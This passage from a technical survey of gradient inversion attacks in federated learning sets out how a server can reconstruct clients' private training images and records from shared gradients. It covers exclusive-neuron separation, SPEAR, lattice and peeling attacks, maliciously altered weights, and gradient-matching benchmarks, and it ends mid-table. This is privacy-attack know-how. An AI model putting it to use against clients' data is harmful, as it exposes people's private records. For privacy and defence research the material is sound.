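Wang and colleagues extend the attack to deeper networks by reducing them to the case of one hidden layer. This requires an active server, which chooses weights that make the earlier layers pass the input on unchanged. With ReLU, 2d neurons are enough for a d-dimensional input, since half can carry the positive parts of the input and half the negative parts. A client that inspects the weights could notice the pattern.

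A passive server must instead rely on the earlier layers being random. Random tanh and sigmoid layers can be inverted if they are at least as wide as their input, and random ReLU layers can be inverted with high probability if they are several times wider than their input. The attacker recovers the last hidden layer's input and then works back to the data, but inverting the earlier layers can magnify the error. Random layers can also make different inputs more alike. After one wide sigmoid layer with standard normal weights, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.85, because all sigmoid outputs are positive. By the theorem's formula, this similarity alone raises the required width about 46-fold.

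Random weights occur naturally only at the start of training, and even then, the output weights are rarely all set to the same value. *Beyond Gradient and Priors in Privacy Attacks* (Li, Liu and Lei, 2023) adapted the method to pretrained language models such as BERT. The last two layers of these models, the pooler and the classifier, form a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs are features that the rest of the model computes from the text.

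BERT's pooler has 768 neurons, as many as its input has values, which is too few for an accurate decomposition. Li and colleagues therefore widened it to the size of the model's vocabulary, keeping the pretrained weights for the original neurons and drawing the new neurons' weights at random. They tried tanh, ReLU, SeLU (a variant of ReLU whose output is negative for negative inputs) and t³ + t² as activations. The method recovers only the directions of the features, which then guide a search for the text. They ordered the recovered features by comparing them with the true ones, which a real attacker could not do. The server must also alter the model, so a passive server cannot carry out the attack.

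Liu and colleagues call the original design impractical and use it only to recover features inside a larger network. They tested this on a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 for one epoch. Recovery of individual examples became much worse when several belonged to the same class, as the theorem's dependence on π would suggest, since images of one class tend to have similar features. The recovered span of the features remained accurate, so they measured how far the true features lie from it. Without a defence, this error was 0.171 for one image and 0.175 for eight. But the second-order sum already determines the span, so these figures do not show that the third-order step can separate the examples of a batch in a trained network.

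## Separating a batch through ReLU neurons

An attacker can separate a batch more directly with ReLU neurons than with the third-order sum, which requires very wide layers with random weights. An input that does not activate a ReLU neuron contributes exactly zero to the gradients of that neuron's weights and bias. Sigmoid and tanh never produce such zeros, because their slopes are positive everywhere.

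An exclusively activated neuron is on for only one input in the batch, so dividing its weight gradient by its bias derivative gives that input exactly. But the attacker does not see which neurons are exclusive, and the same division at a shared neuron gives a vector of the same length that may also look like an input.

Exclusive neurons, which only one input in the batch activates, quickly become rare as the batch grows. If each of b inputs activated each neuron independently with probability one half, a neuron would be exclusive with probability b/2ᵇ. A layer of 1,000 neurons would then have about 31 exclusive neurons for a batch of eight, but usually none for a batch of 16.

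### Finding the exclusive neurons

Pan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for separating a batch in a fully connected ReLU network with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. Each input must have at least two exclusively activated neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in every other ReLU layer. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. **Find the exclusive neurons in the last ReLU layer.** The derivative for the weight from a neuron to an output adds up, over the inputs, the output's sensitivity times the neuron's activation. At an exclusive neuron the sum has one term, so dividing the derivative for output c by the derivative for output 1 cancels the activation. If the input's output sensitivities are (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), the results are −2.5 and 1.5 at every neuron exclusive to that input. Shared neurons give mixtures that generally differ from one neuron to the next, so a repeated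 result marks exclusive neurons. This is why the condition asks for two.
2. **Read off the labels.** Only the correct class has a negative sensitivity. In the example, the signs of the ratios identify class 2.
3. **Work back through the layers.** The derivatives of the weights leading into an exclusive neuron are multiples of one input's activations in the layer before. The nonzero entries show which neurons the input turned on there. Comparing these patterns between inputs reveals the exclusive neurons of that layer, and the attacker repeats the step.
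4. **Solve for the inputs.** Once the attacker knows the output sensitivities and which neurons each input turns on, the gradient equations are linear in the inputs.

The ratios in step 1 do not give the overall size of an input's output sensitivities, so the attacker tries values in a small permitted range. The attacker must also work out which inputs activate each shared neuron in the last ReLU layer, and does this by searching for the subset of inputs whose contributions add up to the observed bias derivative.

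Theorem 1 of Pan and colleagues guarantees exact labels under this condition, but only an upper bound on the mean squared error of the inputs. The bound grows with the batch size and with the share of zeros in each layer's gradient, and shrinks as the layers get wider. It reaches zero only if the gradient contains no zeros, so the theorem does not prove exact recovery. However, if the clients train biases in the first layer and the attacker knows which first-layer neurons are exclusive, the ratio gives each input exactly, whatever the size of the output sensitivities.

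In a test on batches of eight CIFAR-10 images that met the condition, the attack recovered every label and reconstructed the images with a mean squared error of 0.001, compared with 0.296 for the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, more than 60 per cent of random batches of eight RetinaMNIST images met the condition. If each neuron fired independently half the time, about 44 per cent would, so real activations are more favourable to the attacker than this simple model predicts. Pan and colleagues also report good results for batches of up to 128 images, but they first altered those images slightly so that each had the exclusive neurons it needed. Unaltered batches of that size would almost never meet the condition.

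### The convex hull limit

Geometry also limits which inputs can have an exclusive neuron. A neuron with weights w_j and bias b_j is on for the inputs on one side of the flat surface w_j·x + b_j = 0, so it can isolate an input only if such a surface separates that input from all the others. This is possible only for a vertex, or corner, of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every input. If the inputs are the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a neuron can isolate 0.2 or 0.9 but not 0.5.

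*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attack relying only on isolation recovers at most as many inputs as the hull has vertices. For random inputs of fixed dimension d, the number of vertices grows more slowly than the batch. The table shows its order of growth and the increase in the d = 2 formula when the batch grows from a thousand inputs to a million.

| Distribution of the inputs | Order of the limit | Order for d = 2 | Increase for d = 2 |
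|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | b^((d−1)/(d+1)) | b^(1/3) | 10-fold |
| Uniform in a cube | (log b)^(d−1) | log b | 2-fold |
| Gaussian | (log b)^((d−1)/2) | √(log b) | 1.4-fold |

The limit matters most for data with few values per record, such as tables. For the ball with d = 784, the exponent is 0.997, so the limit is almost proportional to the batch size. If the inputs are linearly independent, as a batch of 128 photographs normally is, every input is a vertex of the hull, so the hull imposes no limit. Simple isolation fails in that case because a random layer contains too few neurons that isolate an input.

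### Combining zeros with low rank

The attack in *SPEAR* needs no exclusive neurons, so the hull limit does not apply to it. It splits the weight gradient into two factors and looks for the b × b matrix Q that turns the first factor, L, into the matrix of sensitivities, S. Column i of Q, written q_i, satisfies

L·q_i = s_i

where s_i lists the sensitivities of all neurons for input i. In a randomly initialised ReLU network, about half the entries of s_i are zero.

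Suppose the attacker picks b − 1 neurons that are all off for input i. Each corresponding row of L, multiplied by q_i, must give zero. This gives b − 1 linear equations in the b entries of q_i. If the equations are independent, they determine q_i up to a constant factor. Under that condition, two neurons that are off for the first input are enough to do this for q_1 in a batch of three, even if both neurons are on for the second and third inputs.

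The attacker does not know which neurons are off for which input, and therefore draws b − 1 neurons at random, solves the equations and repeats. A draw succeeds for some input with probability of about b/2^(b−1). The attacker must also collect all b columns, and late in the search most successes repeat columns already found. *SPEAR* puts the expected number of draws at about

H_b · 2^(b−1) / (1 − 0.939^(b−1))

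where H_b = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/b, and the denominator allows for draws whose equations are not independent. The formula gives these costs:

| Batch size | Expected draws |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 24 | 4.1 × 10⁷ |
| 50 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10³⁰ |

The attacker also uses the zeros to tell which draws succeeded. For a correct q, about half the entries of L·q are zero. A wrong q mixes several columns of S, and because their zeros fall in different places, few entries of the mixture are zero. For a layer of 400 neurons, the attack discards any q for which fewer than 39.5 per cent of the entries are zero, which rejects a correct column less than once in 100,000 times. The attacker then finds the constant factors from the bias derivatives, each of which is the sum of a row of S. Finally, the attacker runs the recovered inputs through the first layer and checks that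 the neurons they turn on exactly match the nonzero entries of the recovered S.

With a six-layer network of width 200, the attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 images in each of five tests, including one with ImageNet photographs of 720 by 720 pixels. Each test took at most three minutes per batch. At a batch size of 24, the attack recovered only 63 per cent of batches because many needed more than its limit of two billion draws. This network needed about 20 times as many draws as one of width 2,000, for which the formula was accurate. The practical limit is therefore about 25 images per batch.

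*SPEAR++* replaces the random draws with a search by descent. The attacker starts from a random q of length 1 and adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum of the absolute values of L·q, which tends to be smallest when many entries are zero. The attack repeats this from a million starting points. It recovered the following shares of CIFAR-10 batches almost perfectly:

| Neurons in each layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
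|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The gradient probably still determines the batch at the large batch sizes where the search fails. *SPEAR* bounds the probability that even an exhaustive search over all sets of b − 1 neurons misses a column, assuming that the zeros fall independently. Such a search mainly requires every input to leave at least b − 1 neurons off. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each input leaves about 500 off, give or take 16, so the requirement normally holds for batches of up to about 430. The paper's general claim of success for every b below the width is too optimistic, since an input that turns on half of the 1,000 neurons cannot leave 800 off. A wrong q from one of these sets usually gives zeros only at the b − 1 chosen neurons, so it is easy to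 recognise for batches well below 500. At width 1,000, the search fails in practice somewhere between 65 and 150 inputs, but the gradient seems to contain the information it needs for batches several times as large.

The assumption of independent zeros can fail. If two images activate exactly the same first-layer neurons, every mixture of their columns has zeros in the same places, so an attacker cannot use the zeros to distinguish the true columns from the mixtures. Separating the two images would require the later layers' gradients.

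### The hidden subset sum problem

*Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) relates the product of sensitivities and inputs, S·X, to the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. The problem gives a list of numbers, each the sum of some subset of the same b unknown integers, modulo a known number. The task is to find both the integers and the subsets. If every nonzero sensitivity were 1, a neuron's derivative for one pixel position would be such a sum, apart from the factor 1/b, because it would add up that pixel's values over the inputs that activate the neuron.

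The known attacks on this problem use lattices, which are sets of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. The attacker first looks for short integer vectors perpendicular to the observed sums, since these are likely to be perpendicular to the hidden subsets too. The attacker then uses them to compute a lattice that includes the subsets, and searches it for vectors made up only of zeros and ones. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about b⁹ operations for a batch of size b, so doubling the batch multiplies the number of operations by 512. They offer this as an explanation for why gradient inversion gets harder with larger batches.

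The estimate is limited evidence about gradients themselves because it measures how much computation particular algorithms need, and a faster method may exist. It also relies on the assumption that all sensitivities equal 1, but in real networks they differ in size and sign from one input to the next. If they did all equal 1, b times a neuron's bias derivative would be the number of inputs that turn the neuron on, and the attacker could find the exclusive neurons by looking for a value of 1.

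The lattice attack also assumes that the true subsets are the only vectors of zeros and ones in the lattice. Suppose two inputs have pixel values 0.2 and 0.5. If neuron A is on for both inputs and neuron B only for the first, the sums are 0.7 and 0.2. Two inputs with values 0.7 and 0.2 give the same sums if the first turns on only A and the second only B. This ambiguity arises whenever one input's active neurons are a subset of another's, which is unlikely in a wide random layer.

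### Subtracting recovered inputs

An attacker who has recovered one input and its label can calculate that input's contribution to the gradient and subtract it. This leaves the gradient of the other inputs, in which more neurons may be exclusive to one input. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, by Saeed Shariati and Mohsen Alambardar Meybodi, presents an attack based on this step. The attack resembles the decoding of Luby transform codes, which protect messages against lost data by sending sums of randomly chosen pieces.

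A batch of three two-pixel inputs shows how it works. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so no neuron can isolate it while both are in the batch. To keep the arithmetic short, the loss is ½(f − y)², labels are 0 or 1, and the output f is the sum of three hidden ReLU neurons:

- Neuron 1 has weights (1, −1) and bias −0.2.
- Neuron 2 has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.3.
- Neuron 3 has weights (0, 1) and bias −0.3.

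| Input | Label | Neurons turned on | Prediction | Sensitivity of these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| x₂ = (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| x₃ = (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The server sees none of this table. It receives only the derivatives, shown here multiplied by three to undo the averaging:

| Neuron | Weight derivatives | Bias derivative | Ratio |
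|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08, 0.12 | 1.2 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | 0.78, −0.18 | 0.6 | (1.3, −0.3) |
| 3 | −0.34, −0.66 | −1.0 | (0.34, 0.66) |

The ratio at neuron 2 is outside the pixel range, but the other two could both be images. The server tests each one by running it through its own copy of the network. The candidate (0.9, 0.1) gives a prediction of 1.2, so neuron 1's sensitivity would be 1.2 with label 0 and 0.2 with label 1. The observed bias derivative is 1.2, so the server accepts the candidate with label 0. The candidate (0.34, 0.66) gives a prediction of 0.4, so the sensitivity would be 0.4 or −0.6. Neither matches the observed −1.0, so the server rejects it.

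The server then subtracts the contribution of x₁. At neuron 2, this leaves weight derivatives of (−0.30, −0.30) and a bias derivative of −0.6, so the ratio is now (0.5, 0.5). This is x₃, and it passes the test with label 1. Subtracting x₃ as well leaves neuron 3 with weight derivatives of (−0.04, −0.36) and a bias derivative of −0.4, which give the remaining input, (0.1, 0.9). Subtraction gets past the hull limit here because removing x₁ made x₃ an end point of the hull of the remaining inputs.

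The loop stops when no remaining neuron is exclusive. A neuron can become exclusive only once, so it yields at most one input. Recovering the whole batch therefore requires at least as many first-layer neurons as inputs.

Shariati and Meybodi tested a passive server on randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The table gives the average share of a batch's inputs that the server recovered.

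| Data | b = 64 | b = 128 | b = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

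Near-complete recovery at a batch size of 128 thus applies to ImageNet and CIFAR-100, not to images in general. The shares also count single inputs, while those in the *SPEAR++* tests count whole batches, so the two are not directly comparable.

If neurons fired independently half the time, the loop could not start at these batch sizes, because the expected number of exclusive neurons among 1,000 would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ for a batch of 128. Real neurons fire at widely different rates because the images in a collection share a common average. A neuron whose weights point towards the average image fires for almost every input, while one whose weights point away from it fires only for unusual inputs. If firing rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one neuron in b + 1 would be exclusive, or about eight in 1,000 for a batch of 128. MNIST digits are mostly black, so their average is small compared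 with the differences between them, which may be why the attack does so badly on them.

Unusual inputs therefore leak first. In ImageNet, these are mostly dark images. In one batch of 256, the loop recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 inputs in successive passes and then stopped, leaving 195 mixed together.

An active server can choose first-layer parameters that make most neurons fire for only a few inputs. Shariati and Meybodi report that an earlier attack of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100, and that combining altered parameters with subtraction recovers more than 90 per cent of the inputs in batches of several hundred on many datasets. Other attacks run over several rounds and require the client to use the same data each time. Clients that inspect the model may notice some of these changes. These results depend on the server choosing the weights, so they do not carry over to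 the weights that honest training produces.

### What a certificate proves

In the example, the server tested each candidate with what Shariati and Meybodi call a certificate. For every possible label, the server predicts the sensitivities of the neurons that gave the candidate and compares them with the observed bias derivatives. A true input always passes with its own label. With randomly drawn weights, two labels almost never give the same predicted sensitivity, so the test also identifies the label. The final check in *SPEAR* plays a similar role for a whole batch.

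A passed test is strong evidence, but Shariati and Meybodi do not prove that a mixture of inputs always fails. The test depends on there being few possible labels, so that a mixture can pass only by coincidence. It breaks down if labels can be any real number. Take a network with one input value, one hidden neuron and one output, with all weights 1, all biases 0 and the squared loss. These two batches have the same gradient in every entry:

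| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch A | input 0.5, label 1 | input 0, label 0 |
| Batch B | input 0.4, label 0.65 | input 0.6, label 0.85 |

The hidden neuron's ratio is 0.5 for both batches, and the test accepts the input 0.5 with label 1. Batch A contains this example, but batch B does not.

If the subtraction loop recovers a whole batch, no other batch of the same size can produce the same gradient with the same neurons becoming exclusive in the same order. The first neuron's ratio would give the same input for both batches, and its sensitivity would give the same label. Subtracting that example from both leaves equal gradients, so the argument repeats until the batches agree completely. A different batch of the same size with the same gradient would therefore have to turn some of these neurons on or off differently. With far more gradient entries than unknowns,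 this would take a remarkable coincidence, though no proof excludes it.

A complete recovery also implies that the matrix S has rank b, because each neuron in the sequence is on for the input it reveals and off for all inputs recovered later. In narrow networks, changes that leave the first layer's outputs fixed produce infinitely many substitute batches, but when S has rank b, the only such change is zero.

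In their later paper, *No More Guessing*, Diana and colleagues obtain a certificate that also works for real-valued labels, but it needs an active server and more than one gradient of the same data. The server divides the input space into parallel slices and sets up the model so that it can calculate one vector per slice, which is the sum of the inputs in that slice, each multiplied by the slope of the loss for that input. In the next round, the server changes the last layer's weights at random, which changes the slopes, and cuts slices into thinner ones.

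If a slice holds one input, its old vector is a multiple of the new one. If it holds two inputs that are still in the same piece, their mixture has changed, so the old vector points in a different direction. Proposition 4.1 generalises this to any number of inputs. If the old vector is a combination of the new ones, then with probability 1 every nonempty piece holds exactly one input.

The proposition requires linear independence only among the inputs in one slice, so the batch can contain many more records than each record has values. In a test on 2,048 census income records, the attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack by the same group needed 20 rounds, even though it was given information about the spacing of the records that a real attacker would lack. After four rounds, about 30 per cent of the earlier attack's reconstructions were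 wrong, and the attacker could not tell from the gradients which ones.

This certificate does not settle whether a single gradient determines a batch, because the server detects a mixture by comparing gradients of the same batch from two rounds, between which the weights change randomly.

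## How gradient matching fares in experiments

The attacks that separate a batch exactly rely on a fully connected layer close to the data, and usually on the zeros that ReLU produces. Gradient matching needs neither, because it adjusts dummy data until their gradient is close to the observed one. An attacker can therefore try it on any network whose gradients they can compute. In practice, the reconstructions get worse as batches grow and as training proceeds. Researchers disagree about whether this is because several batches fit the gradient or because the search fails to find the only one that does.

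Most experiments score a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so an error of 0.01 scores 20, and each tenfold reduction in error adds 10. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a blank image in the dataset's average colour would score about 12.

### Early results, 2019 to 2021

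Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in 2019 and used it to recover batches of up to eight small images. Geiping and colleagues point out that the conditions were favourable. The network had four layers, smooth sigmoid activations, no strides, a large fully connected layer and random weights drawn from a uniform distribution. The search used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from changes in its slope.

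Geiping and colleagues repeated this search on 100 CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and allowed it 16 restarts per image. They compared it with their own version, which matches only the direction of the gradient (measured by cosine similarity) and ignores its length. Their version also replaces L-BFGS with Adam, a method that uses only slopes, keeps pixels between 0 and 1, and adds a small penalty on total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels. The average PSNRs were:

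| Network | Weights | Original search | Geiping and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, sigmoid | random | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Four layers, sigmoid | trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 20-layer ResNet, ReLU | random | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 20-layer ResNet, ReLU | trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The original search reconstructed images almost exactly in the setting of its first experiments but poorly everywhere else. On the trained ResNet, its reconstructions were less accurate than a blank image would have been.

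A further test on a trained ResNet-18 changed one component of the method at a time. The full method scored 20.1. It scored 20.0 without the total variation penalty, 15.1 with squared distance in place of cosine similarity, and 5.1 with L-BFGS in place of Adam. The choice of optimiser does not affect how many images fit a gradient, so the drop to 5.1 is entirely a failure of search.

The result for cosine similarity supports the same conclusion. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient, which can only add solutions. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, for example, all rescaled copies of an image have gradients in the same direction, so cosine similarity cannot determine the image's brightness. It still produced better images on the ResNet.

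Geiping and colleagues also tried to reconstruct 100 CIFAR-100 images from their averaged gradient. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but in a few the object was easy to identify. They had expected the averaging to distort all images equally. The average reconstruction score for a large batch can therefore be poor even when a few of its images are recognisable.

GradInversion, which Yin and colleagues published in 2021, extended gradient matching to batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs. It adds a penalty that favours dummy images whose features have the right means and variances, the statistics that batch normalisation uses to rescale a layer's features. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reconstructions at that batch size as low fidelity. If the client reports the exact statistics of its batch, the attacker has more equations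 than the gradient supplies, so a successful reconstruction does not show that the gradient alone determines the batch. Yin and colleagues also tried statistics from the whole data collection, which helped almost as much. These amount to a prior, meaning knowledge about what the data look like.

### Sigmoid against leaky ReLU

Zhu and Blaschko ran gradient matching and their own layer-by-layer attack, R-GAP, on the four-layer network from the 2019 experiments. They then replaced the network's sigmoid activations with leaky ReLU and ran both attacks again. The table gives the mean squared errors for single images.

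| Attack | Sigmoid | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻² |
| R-GAP | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient matching, started from R-GAP's result | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

With leaky ReLU, the error of gradient matching rose more than a million-fold, to about that of a blank image. The gradients still determined the data, because R-GAP recovered each pixel to within about 0.00001. R-GAP solves linear equations and returns the smallest solution if there are several, so it could not have come this close unless the equations determined the image.

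In a leaky ReLU network with two classes and no biases, however, an image and a rescaled copy of it can produce the same gradient. Such a copy cannot explain the last row, where the search started from an almost perfect image with a matching error near zero and ended with an error three million times larger. A second solution elsewhere would not drive the search away from a correct one.

Zhu and Blaschko attribute the results in the table to the condition numbers of R-GAP's equations, which measure how strongly the equations magnify errors. For the first convolutional layer, the condition number was about 18,000 with sigmoid and 1,200 with leaky ReLU. This explains R-GAP's results, since R-GAP passes its errors from layer to layer. They also suggest that the larger condition numbers helped gradient matching by forcing it to be precise, which is less convincing because poor conditioning normally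 slows a search down.

### Why ReLU hinders the search

The second derivatives of the activation function offer a better explanation. Write g_i(x′) for entry i of the dummy data's gradient and g_i for the observed entry. The matching error is D = Σ_i (g_i(x′) − g_i)², and its slope with respect to dummy pixel k is

∂D/∂x′_k = 2·Σ_i (g_i(x′) − g_i)·∂g_i/∂x′_k

Each g_i is a derivative of the loss, so the search needs second derivatives of the network. A neuron's contribution to g_i contains the slope of its activation function, σ′(z), so the slope of D contains σ″(z). For sigmoid, σ″ is smooth, but for ReLU it is zero everywhere except at the point where the neuron switches on, where it does not exist. The slope of D therefore does not reflect how the gradient would change if a neuron switched on or off.

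A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows the effect. The hidden neuron has weight 1 and bias −0.5, the output has weight 1 and bias 0, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². The true input is 0.9. With ReLU, the gradient determines this input, because dividing the hidden neuron's weight derivative (−0.54) by its bias derivative (−0.6) gives 0.9. The table gives the matching error at several dummy inputs.

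| Dummy input | D with ReLU | D with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.869 | 0.0354 |
| 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.0178 |
| 0.6 | 0.203 | 0.0062 |
| 0.8 | 0.021 | 0.0007 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With sigmoid, D falls steadily towards the true input. With ReLU, D is constant for inputs below 0.5, so a search that starts at 0.2 never moves. At 0.5 the neuron switches on and D drops suddenly to about 0.38. In a real network other neurons are usually active, so D is rarely flat, but it can jump wherever a neuron switches. Leaky ReLU causes similar jumps because its slope changes abruptly from a small constant to 1.

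L-BFGS is affected most because it estimates the curvature of D, which depends on third derivatives of the network. Geiping and colleagues argue that this makes L-BFGS unsuitable for ReLU. Adam needs only the slope of D, which still exists between the jumps.

Sigmoid has another advantage besides smoothness. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tests CI-Net, an attack that adjusts the weights of an image generator until its output has the right gradient. CI-Net worked on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations and failed with every other activation function tested. The paper's explanation is that most inputs to the activation functions lay between −2 and 2, where sigmoid is nearly a straight line. The same near-linearity makes sigmoid the least favourable of the common activations for the tensor attack of Wang and colleagues, which has to separate the images in a batch.

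### Batch size, repeated labels and training

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* also compares a broad range of attacks. It tests gradient matching by running the method of Geiping and colleagues on 64 images from each of several collections, with up to 24,000 search steps. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolutions, deeper networks and trained weights. Depth had such a strong effect that the attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on a batch of 64 with ResNet-18. The paper attributes this to local minima, points where the search gets stuck because every small change increases the matching error.

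The paper offers a theorem to explain the effect of batch size and resolution. It bounds the distance between the reconstruction and the true batch by a quantity that grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the batch. But the theorem assumes that the function the search minimises is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Such a function has exactly one minimum, so the assumption already implies that the solution is unique and that a search can find it. The bound also concerns the total distance over all pixels, which would grow in the same way if the average error per pixel stayed constant, so it does not predict the fall in PSNR.

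Repeated labels matter even when the batch size stays the same. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR fell as more images shared a label:

| Images with the same label | PSNR | Cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the batch's |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 0.95 |

When the similarity between the images' gradients is close to 1, replacing the batch with copies of one of its images barely changes the direction of the gradient. The gradients still differ, so uniqueness may hold, but a small matching error no longer guarantees a small error in the images. Swapping images with the same label also leaves the gradient unchanged, and the optimization may pull a dummy image towards two of them at once. Geiping and colleagues used only batches with distinct labels to avoid this.

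Training has a similar effect. Gradients from a trained network are much shorter and differ less between images than those from an untrained one. Geiping and colleagues saw reconstructions from trained networks drift towards features typical of the class, such as an owl with unusually large eyes. Objects also moved or appeared twice, which they attribute to training on randomly altered copies of images. A trained classifier acts as a weak prior that can pull a reconstruction away from the original image.

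### Better searches on the same gradients

Fan and colleagues' FedLeak attack needs no auxiliary data. It matches only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the dummy gradient, using a matching error that combines absolute differences with cosine similarity. At each step, it averages the slope of this error at the dummy data with the slope at a point slightly further along, which shortens the step when the two disagree. It also penalizes total variation and large activations inside the network.

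They tested it on a ResNet-10 that had been through training on ImageNet, at six stages of federated training. The PSNRs for CIFAR-10 were:

| Batch size | Zhao and colleagues (2020) | Geiping and colleagues | GradInversion | FedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 23.1 |
| 32 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

FedLeak recovered recognisable pictures from gradients on which the older attacks scored below a blank image. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Fan and colleagues ran the older attacks with default settings. Geiping and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the scenario and that a failure with default settings does not show that the data are safe. Still, the gradients held far more information than the older attacks extracted.

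FedLeak's results are also evidence that the older attacks did not fail for lack of equations. FedLeak did about as well with only the largest 20 per cent of the gradient entries as with all of them, while the smallest 20 per cent gave very poor images. If a shortage of equations had been the problem, discarding most of them should have made the results worse.

FedLeak's scores are also lower for larger batches and for trained models. On 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs, they fell from 20.1 for batches of 16 to 19.0 for batches of 64. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue in batches of 64, the score was 18.3 with random weights and 16.1 with pretrained ones.

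FedLeak's results for network size contradict those in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. For 32 tissue images, going from 10 to 34 layers raised FedLeak's score from 17.7 to 18.9, and making the 10-layer network five times wider raised it to 19.4. Geiping and colleagues found that width helped but depth made little difference. A larger network supplies more equations but also makes the function to be minimised more complicated, so the net effect probably depends on the search method.

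Fan and colleagues also tested whether bad reconstructions are alternative solutions. They used the method of Zhao and colleagues to attack single images in a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The search ended with a PSNR of 10 to 11 and a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 between the dummy gradient and the true one. Adding random noise of 16/255 to every pixel of the true images moved the gradient by less than 0.1. The reconstructions therefore matched the true gradient less closely than noisy copies of the originals did, so they were not alternative solutions. Restarting the search or temporarily enlarging its steps did not help.

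To explain the failure, they derive a condition for progress. Let x be the true image, x′ the dummy image and ∇D the slope of the matching error. Suppose that

(x′ − x)·∇D > μ‖x′ − x‖² and ‖∇D‖² < L‖x′ − x‖²

A step of size η then multiplies the squared distance to the true image by less than 1 − 2ημ + η²L, so the dummy image gets closer if η is below 2μ/L. During an ordinary search, 2μ/L was tiny and erratic, while FedLeak kept it larger and steadier. This measurement alone does not show that the solution is unique, because a search heading for a second solution would also make no progress towards the true image. The large matching error is stronger evidence of uniqueness.

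Fan and colleagues claim too much when they argue that the solution is very likely unique. They rely on the large number of parameters and on the theorem of Geiping and colleagues for fully connected layers, which they extend to convolutional and attention layers "to some extent". That theorem can fail when weights are shared, and if the first layer gives too few equations, many solutions remain however large the rest of the network is. A footnote also excludes cases where different batches happen to have the same average gradient. For f(x) = x², for example, the derivatives at 3 and −1 have the same sum as those at 0 and 2. Their argument therefore covers only single images, while most of their experiments use batches of 16 to 64.

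Bouros and Liavas's attack uses the span or affine hull of each fully connected layer's inputs, which the gradient usually reveals but an ordinary search uses poorly. The attack either penalises dummy inputs that lie outside this space (the "soft" variants) or searches only within it (the "hard" variants). They tested it on trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and measured errors by LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network computes from them. Lower scores are better.

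With leaky ReLU and batches of 128 Tiny-ImageNet images, the soft affine variant scored 0.092 and the method of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.406 (lower is better). With ReLU, the scores rose to 0.664 and 0.726. Bouros and Liavas attribute the worse ReLU results to the second layer, where at most ten neurons were active, too few to estimate the space. The Cocktail Party Attack, an older method that looks for statistically independent images in one layer's gradient, scored about 0.27 with either activation, so the first layer's gradient still held much of the information that gradient matching did not recover.

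### Assuming too large a batch

Gradient matching needs to know how many dummy images to adjust. Bouros and Liavas found that guessing too few made reconstructions worse, while guessing too many usually did no harm and often helped. The LPIPS scores for CIFAR-10 with ReLU were:

| True batch size | Assumed batch size | Geiping and colleagues | Soft linear | Soft affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
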